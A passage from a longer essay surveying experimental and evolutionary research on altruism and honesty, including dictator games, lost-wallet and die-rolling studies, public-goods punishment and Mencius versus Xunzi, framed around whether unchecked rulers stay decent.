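In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (2007), the economist John List kept anonymity the same and varied the dictator's choices. He gave both students in each pair $5, and gave one of them, the dictator, another $5. In the baseline version, the dictator could give the other student none, some or all of the extra $5. Of 24 dictators, 17 gave something, and the average gift was $1.33.

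In a second version, the dictator could do all of that or take $1 from the other student. A person who gives $2 because she wants the stranger to have $2 more should still give it, since she can still make the same gift. But only 16 of 46 dictators gave anything. When dictators could take up to $5, only five of 50 gave, and the 50 dictators took an average of $2.48.

List thinks that people infer from the options what others expect of them. If a dictator can only give, keeping all her money is the meanest thing she can do, but it looks quite moderate if she could also have taken the stranger's. On this account, people do much of their giving in the usual game to avoid looking like the worst sort of person, perhaps even to themselves. Bardsley, who had run a similar game before List, concluded that generosity towards strangers in the dictator game may be an artefact of the experiment.

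Engel reported that giving people the option to take money had no significant effect on how much they gave. Zhang and Ortmann reanalysed his data in 2014 and confirmed most of his conclusions, but found that this option substantially reduced giving. The effect may depend on the recipient. Other researchers replaced the stranger with a charity and found that people gave just as often when they could take money from it.

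In List's last version, the students first earned their money by sorting mail for half an hour. Of 47 dictators, 13 took something and three gave something. The other 31 (66%) left the other student's money alone, although they could have taken $5 of it with no risk of retaliation from him. Their restraint is easy to overlook because they weren't generous, but most people who live under a powerful ruler would probably settle for being left alone.

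### Choosing not to know

A dictator may also be able to avoid learning how her choice affects the other person. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, Kuang, Dana and Weber offered dictators two options. Option A paid the dictator $6 and the other player $1, while option B paid each $5. When dictators could see these payoffs, 74% gave up a dollar and chose B.

In another version, a coin toss had decided whether the other player's payments were as above or swapped, so that A paid him $5 and B paid him $1. The dictator could see her own payments but not his, though she could reveal his for free by clicking a button. A person who cared about the other player would click, and choose B if A would hurt him. About half of the dictators didn't click, and when the payments were as above, only 37% chose B, the fair option.

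Perhaps some people stayed ignorant only because they were lazy or impatient. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, ruled this out by using paper folders instead of a button, so that staying ignorant took as much time and effort as finding out. They also made the choices anonymous, so that even they couldn't tell who had made each one. Still, 53% chose ignorance, and 22% chose fairly in the conflicting version, compared with 78% when everyone knew the payments. The study had only 27 dictators, so these percentages are rough.

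Later research found a smaller effect. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023), a meta-analysis covering more than 6,500 participants, estimated that 40% of people avoid easily available information about how their actions affect others, and that altruistic behaviour falls by 15.6 percentage points as a result. People who chose to find out were somewhat more generous than people whom the experimenters told, so the option to stay ignorant partly separates those who care about others from those who dislike appearing not to care.

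Someone who avoids the facts isn't exactly callous, since a person who cared only about money could look at the other player's payments without discomfort and choose A anyway. Most dictators choose B once they see the harm, but their decency depends on somebody or something showing it to them. A ruler who would never order a famine might still not ask what happened to the villages whose grain her officials took.

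### Casino chips at the bus stop

Participants in a laboratory know that researchers will study what they do, so p never quite reaches zero. In *Are All Dictator Game Results Artifacts?*, Jeffrey Winking and Nicholas Mizer therefore took the dictator game to Las Vegas. One assistant stood near a bus stop, busy with a phone call. A second approached someone waiting there alone, said he was late for his ride to the airport, and offered the person $20 in casino chips that he had no time to cash. In one version, he also mentioned that the person could split the chips with the man on the phone.

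Nobody shared any chips. The researchers concluded, in an abstract that Decision Science News reprinted, that experiments may substantially exaggerate how often people are generous in natural settings. They also ran an ordinary dictator game with people from the same bus stops, using the same chips. According to the account quoted in *Are all dictator game results artifacts*, these participants agreed to take part in a study and received two envelopes, one marked KEEP and the other GIVE. The labels were a very clear hint that giving was a normal thing to do in the study.

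But the man on the phone needed nothing and had no claim to the chips, and most people would find it odd rather than kind to interrupt a stranger's conversation to give him gambling money. The experiment shows that people don't spontaneously split windfalls equally with strangers, which hardly anyone thought they did. It isn't much evidence about how the same people would treat someone in trouble.

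Jan Stoop found no such gap between the laboratory and ordinary life in a set of dictator experiments published in 2014. He moved step by step from students in a laboratory to members of the public who didn't know they were in an experiment, and the groups were about equally generous. So knowing that researchers are watching doesn't always explain people's generosity, and the details of the situation matter a good deal.

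### Lost wallets

The best-known evidence that people are honest outside the laboratory comes from *Civic honesty around the globe*, a study in which Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues turned in more than 17,000 supposedly lost wallets in 355 cities in 40 countries. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *People Are Surprisingly Honest About Returning Lost Wallets*, an assistant walked into a bank, hotel, museum, police station or similar place, told an employee that he had found the wallet round the corner, and left in a hurry. Each wallet was a transparent case containing business cards with the owner's name and email address. Some contained no money and others held the equivalent of about $13. The researchers then waited to see which employees would write to the owner.

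In a study across 40 countries, 51% of people who received a wallet with money in it contacted the owner, compared with 40% of those who received one without money. According to the University of Michigan, people were more likely to report the wallets with money in 38 of the countries. The University of Zurich reported that most of the economists and members of the public surveyed by the researchers had expected the opposite. Their prediction would make sense if people were honest only when they had little to gain from dishonesty.

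The researchers also tested wallets containing about $94, but only in the United States, Britain and Poland. In those countries, 46% of people reported a wallet with no money, 61% reported one with the small sum and 72% reported one with about $94.

In the decision rule, more money in the wallet raises c, which should make good behaviour rarer. If good behaviour becomes more common instead, something on the left-hand side must have risen faster than c. One candidate is v, because the owner loses more when the wallet holds more. To test this, the researchers removed the key from some wallets. A key matters to its owner but is worthless to a stranger, and people were about nine percentage points more likely to report wallets that had one. The other candidate is self-image. In a survey, people said that the more money a wallet contained, the more keeping it would feel like stealing.

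A selfish explanation is still possible. The owner of a full wallet is more likely to come looking for it, and the employee's colleagues may have seen him take it. The researchers found no sign that security cameras or other people in the room made a difference, which is evidence against a selfish explanation but doesn't rule it out. Employees at a reception desk are also doing a job, so they may behave differently when they find a wallet on an empty street.

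Critics also objected to the study's main outcome, which, as Silicon Canals notes, was an email to the owner, not the return of the wallet. China came at or near the bottom of the ranking, and critics argued that people there use email less and may consider it more responsible to keep a lost wallet safe until somebody collects it. In 2023 Qian Yang and colleagues repeated the study in Chinese cities and also went back for the wallets. They received about as few emails as the original team but recovered most of the wallets. Comparing countries by their emails is therefore risky. The effect of money within a country is more reliable, because the same local customs apply to wallets with and without money.

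### Lying about a die

With the wallets, someone might conceivably have caught the thief, but Urs Fischbacher and Franziska Föllmi-Heusi designed a game in which no one could catch a liar. A participant rolls a die in private and reports the number. Reporting a number from one to five earns her that many Swiss francs, and reporting a six earns nothing. No one can tell whether she lied, but the researchers know that if everyone in a large group were honest, each number would make up about a sixth of the reports.

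A 2013 paper estimated that 39% of participants were fully honest and that about 20% lied as much as they could. Others seem to have lied a little, for instance by reporting a die roll of four, which pays well but looks slightly less suspicious than a five.

In 2019, Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond published an analysis of 90 studies of this kind, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. On average, people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. Raising the stakes from a few cents to $50 made little difference. After comparing many possible explanations with the data, the researchers concluded that people want to be honest and also want others to see them as honest. The wish to be seen as honest explains the cautious fours. Unlike Nora's honesty, the wish to be honest persists when p is as near to zero as an experimenter can make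 it, since people still turn down money.

But a lie in this game hurts only the budget of a research project, so few participants can have told the truth because they cared about the experimenters. Their motive is closer to an attachment to honesty, or a dislike of being a liar, than to concern for anyone's welfare. That motive could sustain much of the good behaviour a society needs, but it offers no protection against a ruler who does harm openly, without lying.

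### Why cooperation decays

In the situations so far, one person decides how to treat another. But when people share a pasture or pay taxes, each person's willingness to do her part may depend on whether the others do theirs.

Economists study this with public-goods games, such as the one Rand and his colleagues used to test intuition. In a common version, each of four players starts with 20 tokens, and every token put in a shared pot pays each player 0.4 tokens. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends up with 32 tokens. If one player keeps everything while the other three contribute everything, that player ends up with 44 and the others with 24 each. Whatever the others do, a player who contributes all 20 tokens ends up with 12 fewer than if they had kept them.

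Players usually start by contributing around half of what they have. Over ten rounds, contributions fall, often to very little. In 2001 Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr suggested that this may happen because many players give less when others do, rather than because they are simply learning to be selfish. They asked 44 participants to fill in a table stating how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the others. About half were conditional cooperators, who gave more if the others gave more. Nearly a third were free riders, who gave nothing whatever the others gave. In a 2018 review of later studies with the same method, Christian Thöni and Stefan Volk classed about six in ten people as conditional cooperators and about two in ten as free riders.

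Most conditional cooperators give slightly less than they expect from the others, which is enough to make contributions fall over time. If each person gives 80% of what the others gave in the previous round, contributions that start at 10 tokens each fall to 8 in the second round, 6.4 in the third and about 1.3 in the tenth, even though nobody's motives have changed. A few free riders would make the decline faster.

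For a conditional cooperator, v is therefore not fixed. She may be willing to make a sacrifice for a group if the others do the same, but not if she would be the only one. Besides her reputation, her good behaviour depends on what she believes about other people. If she wrongly comes to think that everyone is cheating, she will stop cooperating.

### Kindness or confusion?

Maxwell Burton-Chellew, an evolutionary biologist, thinks that researchers have mistaken confusion for kindness. In a 2016 study, he, Claire El Mouden and Stuart West told participants that they would play with computers and that no other person would gain from their contributions. The participants still divided into conditional cooperators and free riders, much as participants do when they play with people. Those who misunderstood how to earn the most money contributed more, and many of them had passed the standard comprehension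 questions.

In 2022 Burton-Chellew studied the restart effect, in which dwindling contributions jump up again when the experimenter unexpectedly announces a new game. He found that the jump disappeared when players couldn't see one another's contributions, as one would expect if they had been giving to encourage others to give. Many economists had taken the jump as a sign of goodwill, but it also occurred when people knew they were playing with computers.

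These results seriously weaken the idea that a contribution in a public-goods game directly measures concern for others, but they don't show that all giving is a mistake. In 2002 Daniel Houser and Robert Kurzban also compared games against people with games against computers, and estimated that confusion accounted for about half of the cooperation. People may also bring habits from daily life to a game with a machine, as Rand thought they do to one-off games, but that wouldn't make those habits insincere when other people are involved.

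Evidence from outside the laboratory is a better reply to the claim that cooperation games measure only confusion. Devesh Rustagi, Stefanie Engel and Michael Kosfeld had members of 49 Ethiopian groups that jointly managed forests play a cooperation game. Groups with more conditional cooperators had forests in better condition, and conditional cooperators spent more time patrolling them. Yet such links don't always appear. Gurven and Winking, in *Collective Action in Action*, compared games with daily life among the Tsimane, who forage and grow crops in lowland Bolivia. How much people gave in the games had no robust relation to how much food they shared, how much they worked with others or what they contributed to a feast. The Ethiopian game may have predicted more because it resembled the task the groups faced.

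### Punishment

In the basic game, conditional cooperators can respond to a free rider only by no longer contributing, which also hurts the other contributors. Fehr and Gächter published an experiment in 2002 that let players punish individuals instead. In it, 240 students played the game with the same 20 tokens and learned after each round what the others had contributed. In some rounds they could then spend their own money to punish one another, and each unit a player spent cost the target three.

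Free riding gains a player 12 tokens, and the other three can wipe out that gain by spending four tokens between them. But each of the three would prefer the other two to pay. The researchers also reshuffled the groups so that no two people ever met again, so if punishment reformed a free rider, the benefit went to strangers. Selfish players would never punish, and if everyone knew this, the threat of punishment would not deter free riding.

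Yet 84% of the students punished someone at least once, and most of the punishment came from people who had given more than average and fell on those who had given less. Contributions rose over the rounds when players could punish and fell when they couldn't. Later work suggests that the group as a whole takes time to benefit, because punishment costs both the punisher and the punished money. When Gächter and colleagues had groups play 50 rounds in a 2008 study, the groups that could punish earned much more than those that couldn't, because after a while the threat of punishment was enough to keep people contributing.

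These students paid to punish although they could expect nothing back, so self-interest doesn't explain what they did. But it doesn't follow that they were kind. Students said that free riders would make them angry, so the punishers may have resembled Butler's vengeful man. As for the free riders who started to contribute, they are in the position of Nora with the law in force. The fine changed what they did, and nobody learned anything about their v. (Fines can even weaken moral motives in some settings.)

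Punishment also doesn't always fall on the selfish. In 2008 Benedikt Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter published results from 16 cities, among them Boston, Copenhagen, Athens, Istanbul and Muscat, where students played ten rounds of a public goods game with the option to punish each other. Almost everywhere, people punished those who gave less than they did. In some cities they also spent a good deal on punishing those who had given at least as much as they had, which the researchers called antisocial punishment.

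Antisocial punishment had large effects on cooperation. The power to punish kept nearly everyone contributing in Boston, where students gave about 18 of their 20 tokens on average. In Athens, where generous students risked being punished, the average was below six. Some of the antisocial punishers were probably taking revenge on people they suspected of punishing them earlier, who tended to be high contributors. Others may have resented anyone who made them look bad. Antisocial punishment was more common in places where people had less faith in the rule of law and were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging.

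## Whether evolution made altruism a mask

People have watched and punished one another for far longer than they have had written laws, so natural selection may have shaped their motives to depend on who is watching. In 2024 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about philosophy and AI safety, wrote about the history of the Chinese Communist Party, whose leader Mao Zedong had struck many people as a sincere idealist when he was young. That history made it hard for Dai to escape the thought that altruism is "merely a mask" that evolution made people wear in some situations and that they discard when it stops being useful, for instance once they have enough power.

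A commenter objected that Julius Caesar rose by organising violence, not by being kind. Dai then restated the idea, saying that people tend to follow their culture's morality as long as it helps them gain power, so they behave altruistically if their culture prizes altruism.

"Mask" can mean several things here, each of which could be true without the next. It may mean only that altruism spread because it benefited the ancestors who had it. It may mean that people who seem kind are secretly after the benefit. Or it may mean that their care is sincere but evolved to lapse when it is no longer beneficial. This last meaning is probably closest to what Dai had in mind.

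### Genes and desires

Biologists call behaviour altruistic if it lowers a creature's own fitness (roughly, how many offspring it leaves) and raises another's. Stich (2016) points out that a paramecium or a petunia could be altruistic in this sense, though neither has a mind. So explaining why kindness spread does not settle what people want when they act kindly.

In *Unto Others* (1998), the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson asked how natural selection would get a parent to look after a child. A parent who wants only to avoid her own distress has to notice that the child is in danger, feel distressed, and believe that a rescue is the best way to feel better. Any of these steps can fail, and she might relieve her distress another way, such as by drinking. A parent who wants the child to be safe needs fewer steps, and a parent with both desires can be moved to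 act by either one. If the desire for the child's safety is available to selection and takes few resources to build, selection should favour parents who have it. The "selfishness" of genes would then be a reason to expect parents to care about their children for the children's own sake.

In *Sober & Wilson's evolutionary arguments for psychological altruism*, Stich finds three of Sober and Wilson's four evolutionary arguments unconvincing on their own terms, and thinks findings from cognitive science leave egoists with several replies to the fourth. One reply is that selection could have made a selfish parent as reliable as an altruistic one by giving her an unshakeable belief that only her child's safety will relieve her. Evolutionary reasoning therefore can't establish that people care about others for those others' sake, which is why experiments such as Batson's matter.

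But we don't have to go that far to answer the cynic. People evolved to want sex because it led to children, but a couple using contraception aren't secretly trying to have a baby. They also still want sex, even though it no longer helps spread their genes. Similarly, someone whose ancestors benefited from being kind isn't necessarily looking for a benefit, and may stay kind even when kindness no longer brings one.

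### Why a conscience can pay

The economist Robert Frank explained in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) why people who are kind only when they calculate that it benefits them could do worse than people who are sincerely kind, even if kindness evolved because of its benefits. Suppose a shop owner wants to open a second branch in a distant town, where she couldn't tell whether the manager was stealing. She won't hire someone who steals whenever it is safe, and if she can find nobody else she won't open the branch. An applicant who would feel too guilty to steal gets a good job, provided the owner can tell that she is honest.

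Collins (2012), in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, explains that Frank saw emotions as commitment devices. Guilt holds people back when a cool calculation favours cheating, and anger drives them to punish a cheat even when doing so leaves them worse off. Because the theory covers anger as well as guilt, it isn't particularly about goodness. Prospect's *Virtue is a grace* notes that Frank's book opens with a massacre of McCoys by Hatfields, two feuding American families. The killers did not benefit from it, but people may be careful not to provoke a family that takes revenge even when it harms itself by doing so.

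This argument depends on whether people can recognise a conscience in others. In 1993 Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan let strangers talk for half an hour before each decided privately whether to cooperate with or cheat the others. The participants predicted one another's choices better than chance, though they made many mistakes.

*Emotions as strategic signals* disputes the game theory in Frank's account. Frank used the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by cheating whatever the other does. But if guilt makes cheating the worse option for someone, she isn't in a prisoner's dilemma. The article still gives emotions a role in assurance games, where each player wants to cooperate as long as the other does. This is a serious correction to Frank's theory, but it barely weakens the idea that guilt is real, because it amounts to saying that people with a conscience want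 different things from people without one.

Timing is a bigger problem. Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015), in *Cooperate without looking*, mention the objection that a person could evolve to be in love today and defect tomorrow. Her feelings would be sincere and show in her face, but she would still leave when a better offer came, so she would be wearing the mask that Dai describes.

### Loyalty without looking

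Hoffman and colleagues proposed a different explanation. They noticed that people admire a colleague who agrees at once to proofread a paper and are a little wary of one who first asks how long it is. Both may do the job equally well this time, but the one who asked might say no to a longer paper.

Their model is a repeated game between two people. At the start of each round, the helper receives a sealed envelope stating how much she would gain by betraying her partner. She may open it before choosing whether to cooperate or betray him. The partner sees whether she looked and what she did, then decides whether to continue. If he does, there is another round with probability w.

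In each round, if the helper cooperates, she gets a and her partner gets b. If she betrays him, he gets d, which is negative, and she gets c_l when the temptation is low, which happens with probability p, or c_h when it is high. Even c_l is greater than a, so she always gains in the short run by betraying him.

If the helper always cooperates and her partner always stays, she can expect a + wa + w²a + …, which adds up to a/(1 − w). Now suppose he leaves anyone who looks. Opening the envelope ends the relationship, so a helper who opens it may as well betray him too, and on average she will gain p·c_l + (1 − p)·c_h by doing so. She therefore has no reason to look or betray as long as

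a/(1 − w) ≥ p·c_l + (1 − p)·c_h

The relationship has to be worth at least the average temptation. If the partner doesn't mind her looking and leaves only when she betrays him, the relationship has to be worth at least the largest temptation, a/(1 − w) ≥ c_h, because she sees that temptation before she chooses.

Take a = 1 and w = 0.9, so that the relationship is worth 10. The temptation is 2 four times out of five and 20 otherwise, for an average of 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 20 = 5.6. Since 10 is more than 5.6 but less than 20, loyalty is stable for a helper who doesn't look and unstable for one who does. Let Ruth, the shopkeeper who never calculated, be the first of these, and Nora the second. The formulas in the paper give these expected totals:

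| The helper's strategy | If the partner leaves anyone who looks | If the partner leaves only after a betrayal |
|---|---|---|
| Never look, always cooperate (Ruth) | 10 | 10 |
| Look, always cooperate | 1 | 10 |
| Look, betray only when the temptation is 20 (Nora) | 4.8 | 17.1 |
| Always betray | 5.6 | 5.6 |

Nora does far better than Ruth if her partner tolerates calculation. Ruth comes out ahead only because people refuse to deal with Nora.

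Whether they should refuse depends on how much a betrayal hurts. A partner is better off without Nora if

p·b + (1 − p)·d < 0

If he gains 1 whenever she cooperates, then with these probabilities he should leave if he loses more than 4 whenever she betrays him. With a loss of 10, for example, staying would leave him 1.2 worse off per round on average. With a loss of 2, he would gain 0.4 per round and could put up with her calculating. This fits the way people resent a supplier who shops around for the best price less than they would resent a spouse who did the same.

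The partner would leave even someone who looked and then cooperated, because looking is a sign that she may betray him later. If he thinks there is even a small chance that she will look, he does better by paying attention to whether she does. The biologist Robert Trivers had the same intuition in 1971, when he wrote that a person who makes amends out of calculation may cheat later when conditions are better for it, for instance because the victim is unlikely to survive.

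Hoffman and colleagues also simulated populations in which strategies spread in proportion to their payoffs. Many populations settled on cooperating without looking when the condition held, but others got stuck with helpers who always betrayed and partners who always left, an outcome that is stable whatever the payoffs. A strategy can spread this way without anyone understanding why it works. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* observes that much of the evolutionary theory of cooperation is neutral at best on whether individuals understand the game they are playing. Love or a sense of honour could likewise spread among people who never think about what they gain from these feelings.

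Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak (2015), in *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game*, found that not looking can be an advantage even in a single encounter, because it makes a person a more attractive partner.

Some experimental evidence supports this. In *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016), participants played economic games in which they could help someone with or without first considering the cost. They were more likely to help without considering it when others could see how they decided, and those who did so later proved more trustworthy. Helping without calculating is therefore a fairly reliable sign of character, but it is also partly a performance, since people do it more when they have an audience.

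### When the partner cannot leave

The partner in the envelope game can always walk away. If he had to keep playing whatever the helper did, she would lose nothing in later rounds by betraying him in this one. Always betraying would earn her an average of 5.6 per round, or 56 over the ten rounds she can expect to play. Loyalty would earn her 1 per round, or 10 in total.

Subjects who cannot remove or escape their ruler are in the same position as this partner. So Dai is right about an important part of this. If loyalty evolved because disloyal people lost their partners, that pressure disappears once nobody can leave, and selection would then favour betrayal.

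But selection changes populations over many generations, so it wouldn't change Ruth's desires when she took power. She was never loyal *in order to* keep her partner, so learning that he is trapped gives her no new reason to betray him. She would stop caring about him only if she also had a disposition to stop caring about people once they could no longer leave. That disposition would have benefited our ancestors only if they gained that kind of power often enough, and if nobody could detect the disposition beforehand. People who could detect it would have avoided them, as they avoid Nora.

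One prediction by Hoffman and colleagues is uncomfortably close to such a switch. They expect people to ignore a single temptation but to fall out of love after a permanent change in their prospects, for example when one partner becomes unexpectedly successful. Absolute power would be about as large a permanent change as anyone could experience. The prediction concerns romance, and they did not test it. Still, a person might not notice ordinary temptations but notice a complete change in her position.

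The model therefore supports Dai's account of where unconditional loyalty came from and why nobody should count on selection to maintain it among rulers. It doesn't support the idea that the loyalty was fake or show that people have the switch. Dai's suggestion that power reveals character needs evidence about people who have power.

### Partly Kantian preferences

In the envelope game people choose their partners and can see whether they calculate. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, removed both features. In their model chance pairs people up, and nobody can see what anyone else wants. They asked which preferences, once common, could hold out against a rare newcomer with different ones. The answer was a person who maximises

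u(x, y) = (1 − κ)·w(x, y) + κ·w(x, x)

Here x is what she does, y is what the other person does, and w is her own fitness payoff. The last term, w(x, x), is what she would get if the other person did the same. The number κ (kappa), between 0 and 1, is her degree of morality. At 0 she is purely selfish, and at 1 she does whatever would serve her best if everybody did it, which resembles Kant's test of whether one could want everyone to act on the same principle.

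For example, suppose two people each decide whether to pay 1 to give the other 3. Paying leaves a person 1 worse off whatever the other does, so a selfish person keeps her money. But if both paid, each would be 2 better off. A partly moral person gives the real loss of 1 a weight of 1 − κ and the imagined gain of 2 from both paying a weight of κ, so she pays if 2κ ≥ 1 − κ, which means κ is at least one third.

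The stable value of κ equals r, the chance that a very rare type meets another of its own type. If pairs form at random, r is zero and selfishness is stable. r is higher where people mostly deal with relatives, who tend to have inherited the same preferences. People in the example would pay if r were one half, as for full siblings, but not if it were one quarter, as for half-siblings.

This is evidence against the view that altruism is a mask, because nobody in the model can see these preferences or gains a reputation from having them. But it isn't evidence that people care about each other. Alger (2023) notes in *Evolutionarily stable preferences* that a person with these preferences would not react to information about how the other is doing. Her motive is closer to Kant's duty than to sympathy, so she could be robustly decent without being fundamentally good. The model also gives both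 people the same options, but a ruler may have options that nobody else has, and she could then easily approve of everyone doing what she does.

When people *can* see one another's preferences, selection may favour sincere altruism or sincere spite, depending on how they make their living. Alger gives the example of two people fishing in the same lake, where each one's catch leaves less for the other. If both care only about themselves, each gets a payoff of 16. If one is known to enjoy the other's losses, he fishes harder and the other cuts back, so the spiteful one gets about 16.02 and the other about 15. By the same reasoning, when one person's effort makes the other's more productive, as in a whaling crew, selection favours people who care somewhat about their partner's success.

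### Coalitions against bullies

Both the envelope game and the lake involve only two people, but a bully in a band of foragers faced everybody else at once. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm thought this explains why so many foragers live without chiefs. In a 1993 survey of accounts of 48 small societies, he found that people deliberately kept would-be leaders down by mocking them, disobeying them, moving away or, in extreme cases, killing them. He called the arrangement a reverse dominance hierarchy, because the weaker members dominate the strong by acting together.

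Richard Lee described both the mild and the severe forms among the !Kung of the Kalahari. When a hunter killed a large animal, the others complained about how thin it was, to keep him from thinking of himself as a chief. After a man named /Twi had killed several people, the community ambushed him, and once he was dead, men and women drove weapons into his body, which made everyone a party to the killing.

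In *Moral Origins* (2012), Boehm argued that this went on long enough to change human nature, because bullies and cheats who couldn't restrain themselves left fewer descendants than people who absorbed the group's rules and felt ashamed before anyone had to punish them. He collected reports on 50 foraging societies that he considered most like those of the late Ice Age and found executions in roughly half.

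Boehm thought that foragers still wished to dominate, but that people who can't be on top would rather have no one above them, and that equality lasts only while they enforce it. This account of the desire for power fits the mask hypothesis fairly well. His account of conscience fits it less well, because a person who has absorbed a rule may keep it even when the band can no longer punish her.

Modern foragers may be poor guides to the distant past. Manvir Singh and Luke Glowacki argued in 2022 that late Ice Age societies probably varied a great deal and that some may have been large, settled and unequal. The foragers of North America's Pacific coast had nobles and slaves. It is also hard to know whether executions were common enough to affect human genetic evolution. Polly Wiessner analysed 308 conversations in which Ju/'hoansi people (a group of !Kung) enforced their norms, and found that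 they did so mostly by talking.

If Boehm is right, hardly anyone before farming had power that the rest of the band could not break, so selection had little chance to shape the supposed switch, a special response to having that power. Emperors with huge harems later showed how many children such power could bring, but only a tiny number of men were ever in that position, and only in the last few thousand years. If unequal societies are much older than Boehm thinks, the switch is more plausible.

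### Calm tempers and planned killing

Richard Wrangham, a primatologist at Harvard, built on Boehm's idea in *The Goodness Paradox* (2019). The paradox is that people are remarkably peaceful in daily life and also capable of massacres. Wrangham argues that people have two kinds of aggression, which evolved separately. Reactive aggression is a heated response to a threat or insult, as in a bar fight. Proactive aggression is planned, and the attacker may be calm. On his view, humans have much less reactive aggression than chimpanzees do, and a great deal of proactive aggression.

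His evidence for the low level of reactive aggression in humans includes a comparison he published with Michael Wilson and Martin Muller in 2006. Chimpanzees attacked members of their own community at least a hundred times as often as people in small-scale societies did, although the two species had similar death rates from fighting between groups. He also notes that modern humans have shorter faces, smaller teeth and less difference between the sexes than their ancestors, and that dogs differ from wolves in some of the same ways. He takes these as signs that humans domesticated themselves. He thinks this happened through planned executions, in which coalitions of calmer men killed the most violent, hot-tempered men over thousands of generations.

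Each step has critics. The best-known support for linking tameness to bodily changes came from Soviet foxes, which developed floppy ears and patchy coats after breeders selected them for friendliness. In 2020 Kathryn Lord and colleagues pointed out that the foxes descended from Canadian fur-farm animals, some of which already had unusual traits before the programme began. Brian Hare, who also believes that humans domesticated themselves, puts more emphasis on the advantages of friendliness than on the killing of bullies. Bonobos are also less violent than chimpanzees, and female bonobos keep males in check by joining forces, without any known executions. Executions would also have required men who already trusted one another enough to conspire, so they can't explain how cooperation began.

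The distinction between the two kinds of aggression is better supported than the account of how it arose, and it matters more for rulers. Planned attacks are more likely when attackers expect to get away unhurt. In a 2014 analysis of killings between chimpanzee communities, the attackers typically outnumbered the victim by about eight to one. A ruler with an army has far better odds than that, and she can order a massacre without losing her temper. Even if her subjects rarely get into fights and she never has, that is little assurance that she won't have people killed when she has a reason to.

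## How upbringing and circumstances shape moral behaviour

Evolution seems to have left people capable of both tenderness and planned cruelty. Which one a person shows depends partly on their upbringing and situation. Mencius and Xunzi disagreed about this more than two thousand years ago, though less than their slogans suggest.

### Sprouts and crooked wood

The Chinese philosopher Mencius, who lived in the fourth century BCE, thought people are born with the beginnings of compassion, shame, respect and a sense of right and wrong. He called these beginnings sprouts. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mencius* explains, sprouts are not yet virtues, because they appear only now and then. A person becomes good by extending these feelings from cases where she already has them to similar cases where she doesn't.

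Mencius's evidence for compassion is the onlooker's alarm for the child at the well, which he says doesn't come from hoping to please the parents or impress the neighbours. In the translation the encyclopedia quotes, he also denies that the onlooker merely dislikes the child's cries, a motive close to the one Hobbes gave for helping the beggar. In a translation on the Wabash Center's website, he instead denies that the onlooker fears criticism. In both versions he rules out selfish motives one by one, as Batson did, but without an experiment. Allinson (1992) thinks the example mirrors and activates people's goodness more than it proves it, presumably because readers feel the alarm themselves. Mencius claims only that the onlooker would feel alarm, not that he would run to the well.

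Mencius knew that people might not extend their compassion very far. A king he advised saw a frightened ox being led to slaughter and spared it, but ordered that a sheep he had not seen be killed instead. Meanwhile, the king's wars and taxes were ruining his subjects. Mencius told him that he evidently had compassion and should extend it to his people. Mencius eventually resigned his office because the king would not adopt his reforms.

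Xunzi thought that people are naturally greedy and envious. In *The Nature of Man is Evil*, he compared them to crooked wood that a carpenter has to steam and bend straight. He argued that a hungry man who lets his elders eat first is acting against his natural feelings, because teachers and ritual have trained him to. Xunzi's idea of ritual included everything from table manners to three years of mourning for a parent, and he thought it trained people's feelings as well as their conduct.

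The two men also meant different things by "nature". Mencius meant what a thing becomes in a healthy environment, so it is an orange tree's nature to bear fruit even though most orange seeds never sprout. Xunzi meant whatever people have from birth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Xunzi*, both believed that everyone can become good and that many people don't. The wording that human nature is *fundamentally* good comes from a later interpretation of Mencius, not from Mencius himself. Zhu Xi, a commentator who lived some 1,500 years after him, popularised that interpretation, and Chinese schoolchildren then memorised the wording for centuries.

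Mencius and Xunzi both expect people to behave well in an orderly society that feeds and teaches them, and most people to behave badly when order collapses. Xunzi says that without rulers, laws and punishments, the strong would immediately rob the weak. Mencius says that only a few people stay good when they are hungry and afraid, and that a government that lets the rest fall into crime and then punishes them is entrapping them.

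When order breaks down and people behave badly, Xunzi would say that the law no longer restrains their selfish desires, while Mencius would say that hunger and fear have overwhelmed their real concern for others. Mencius compares people to Ox Mountain, where woodcutters felled the trees and cattle ate the new shoots, so that visitors assumed nothing had ever grown there. If he is right, people should behave decently again once they are safe, even before anyone rebuilds the courts.

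A better test would be to remove the law but leave people fed, safe and well taught. Mencius would expect most of them to keep behaving tolerably. Xunzi's prediction is less clear than his remarks about collapse suggest. He says elsewhere that wood steamed and bent into a wheel does not straighten again when it dries, so a person thoroughly reshaped by ritual might also stay good without the law. A ruler nobody can remove is in roughly this position, because she has food, guards and probably a good education, but no law above her.

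Modern evidence confirms that upbringing matters, but it doesn't settle whether upbringing nurtures innate goodness, as Mencius thought, or reshapes a bad nature, as Xunzi thought. In 2020 Fabian Kosse and colleagues reported an experiment with several hundred German primary-school children. They randomly chose some children from disadvantaged families to spend time regularly with a mentor, usually a student, for about a year. These children became more generous and trusting than similar children without a mentor, and the difference was still there two years after the programme ended. Either explanation could account for this result.

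### The hurried seminarians

Situationism is the claim that circumstances predict people's conduct better than their character does. Doris made the best-known philosophical case for it in *Lack of Character* (2002). He accepts that a person may behave consistently in similar situations, such as by always being honest about her taxes, but denies that most people have traits such as compassion or honesty that show up reliably across very different situations.

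One of his main examples is an experiment based on the parable of the Good Samaritan, reported in *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (Darley and Batson, 1973). Darley and Batson asked students at Princeton Theological Seminary to walk to another building and record a short talk, either on the parable or on careers for seminary graduates. An assistant told some students that they were late, told others to go straight over, and told the rest that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a shabbily dressed man slumped in a doorway, who coughed and groaned.

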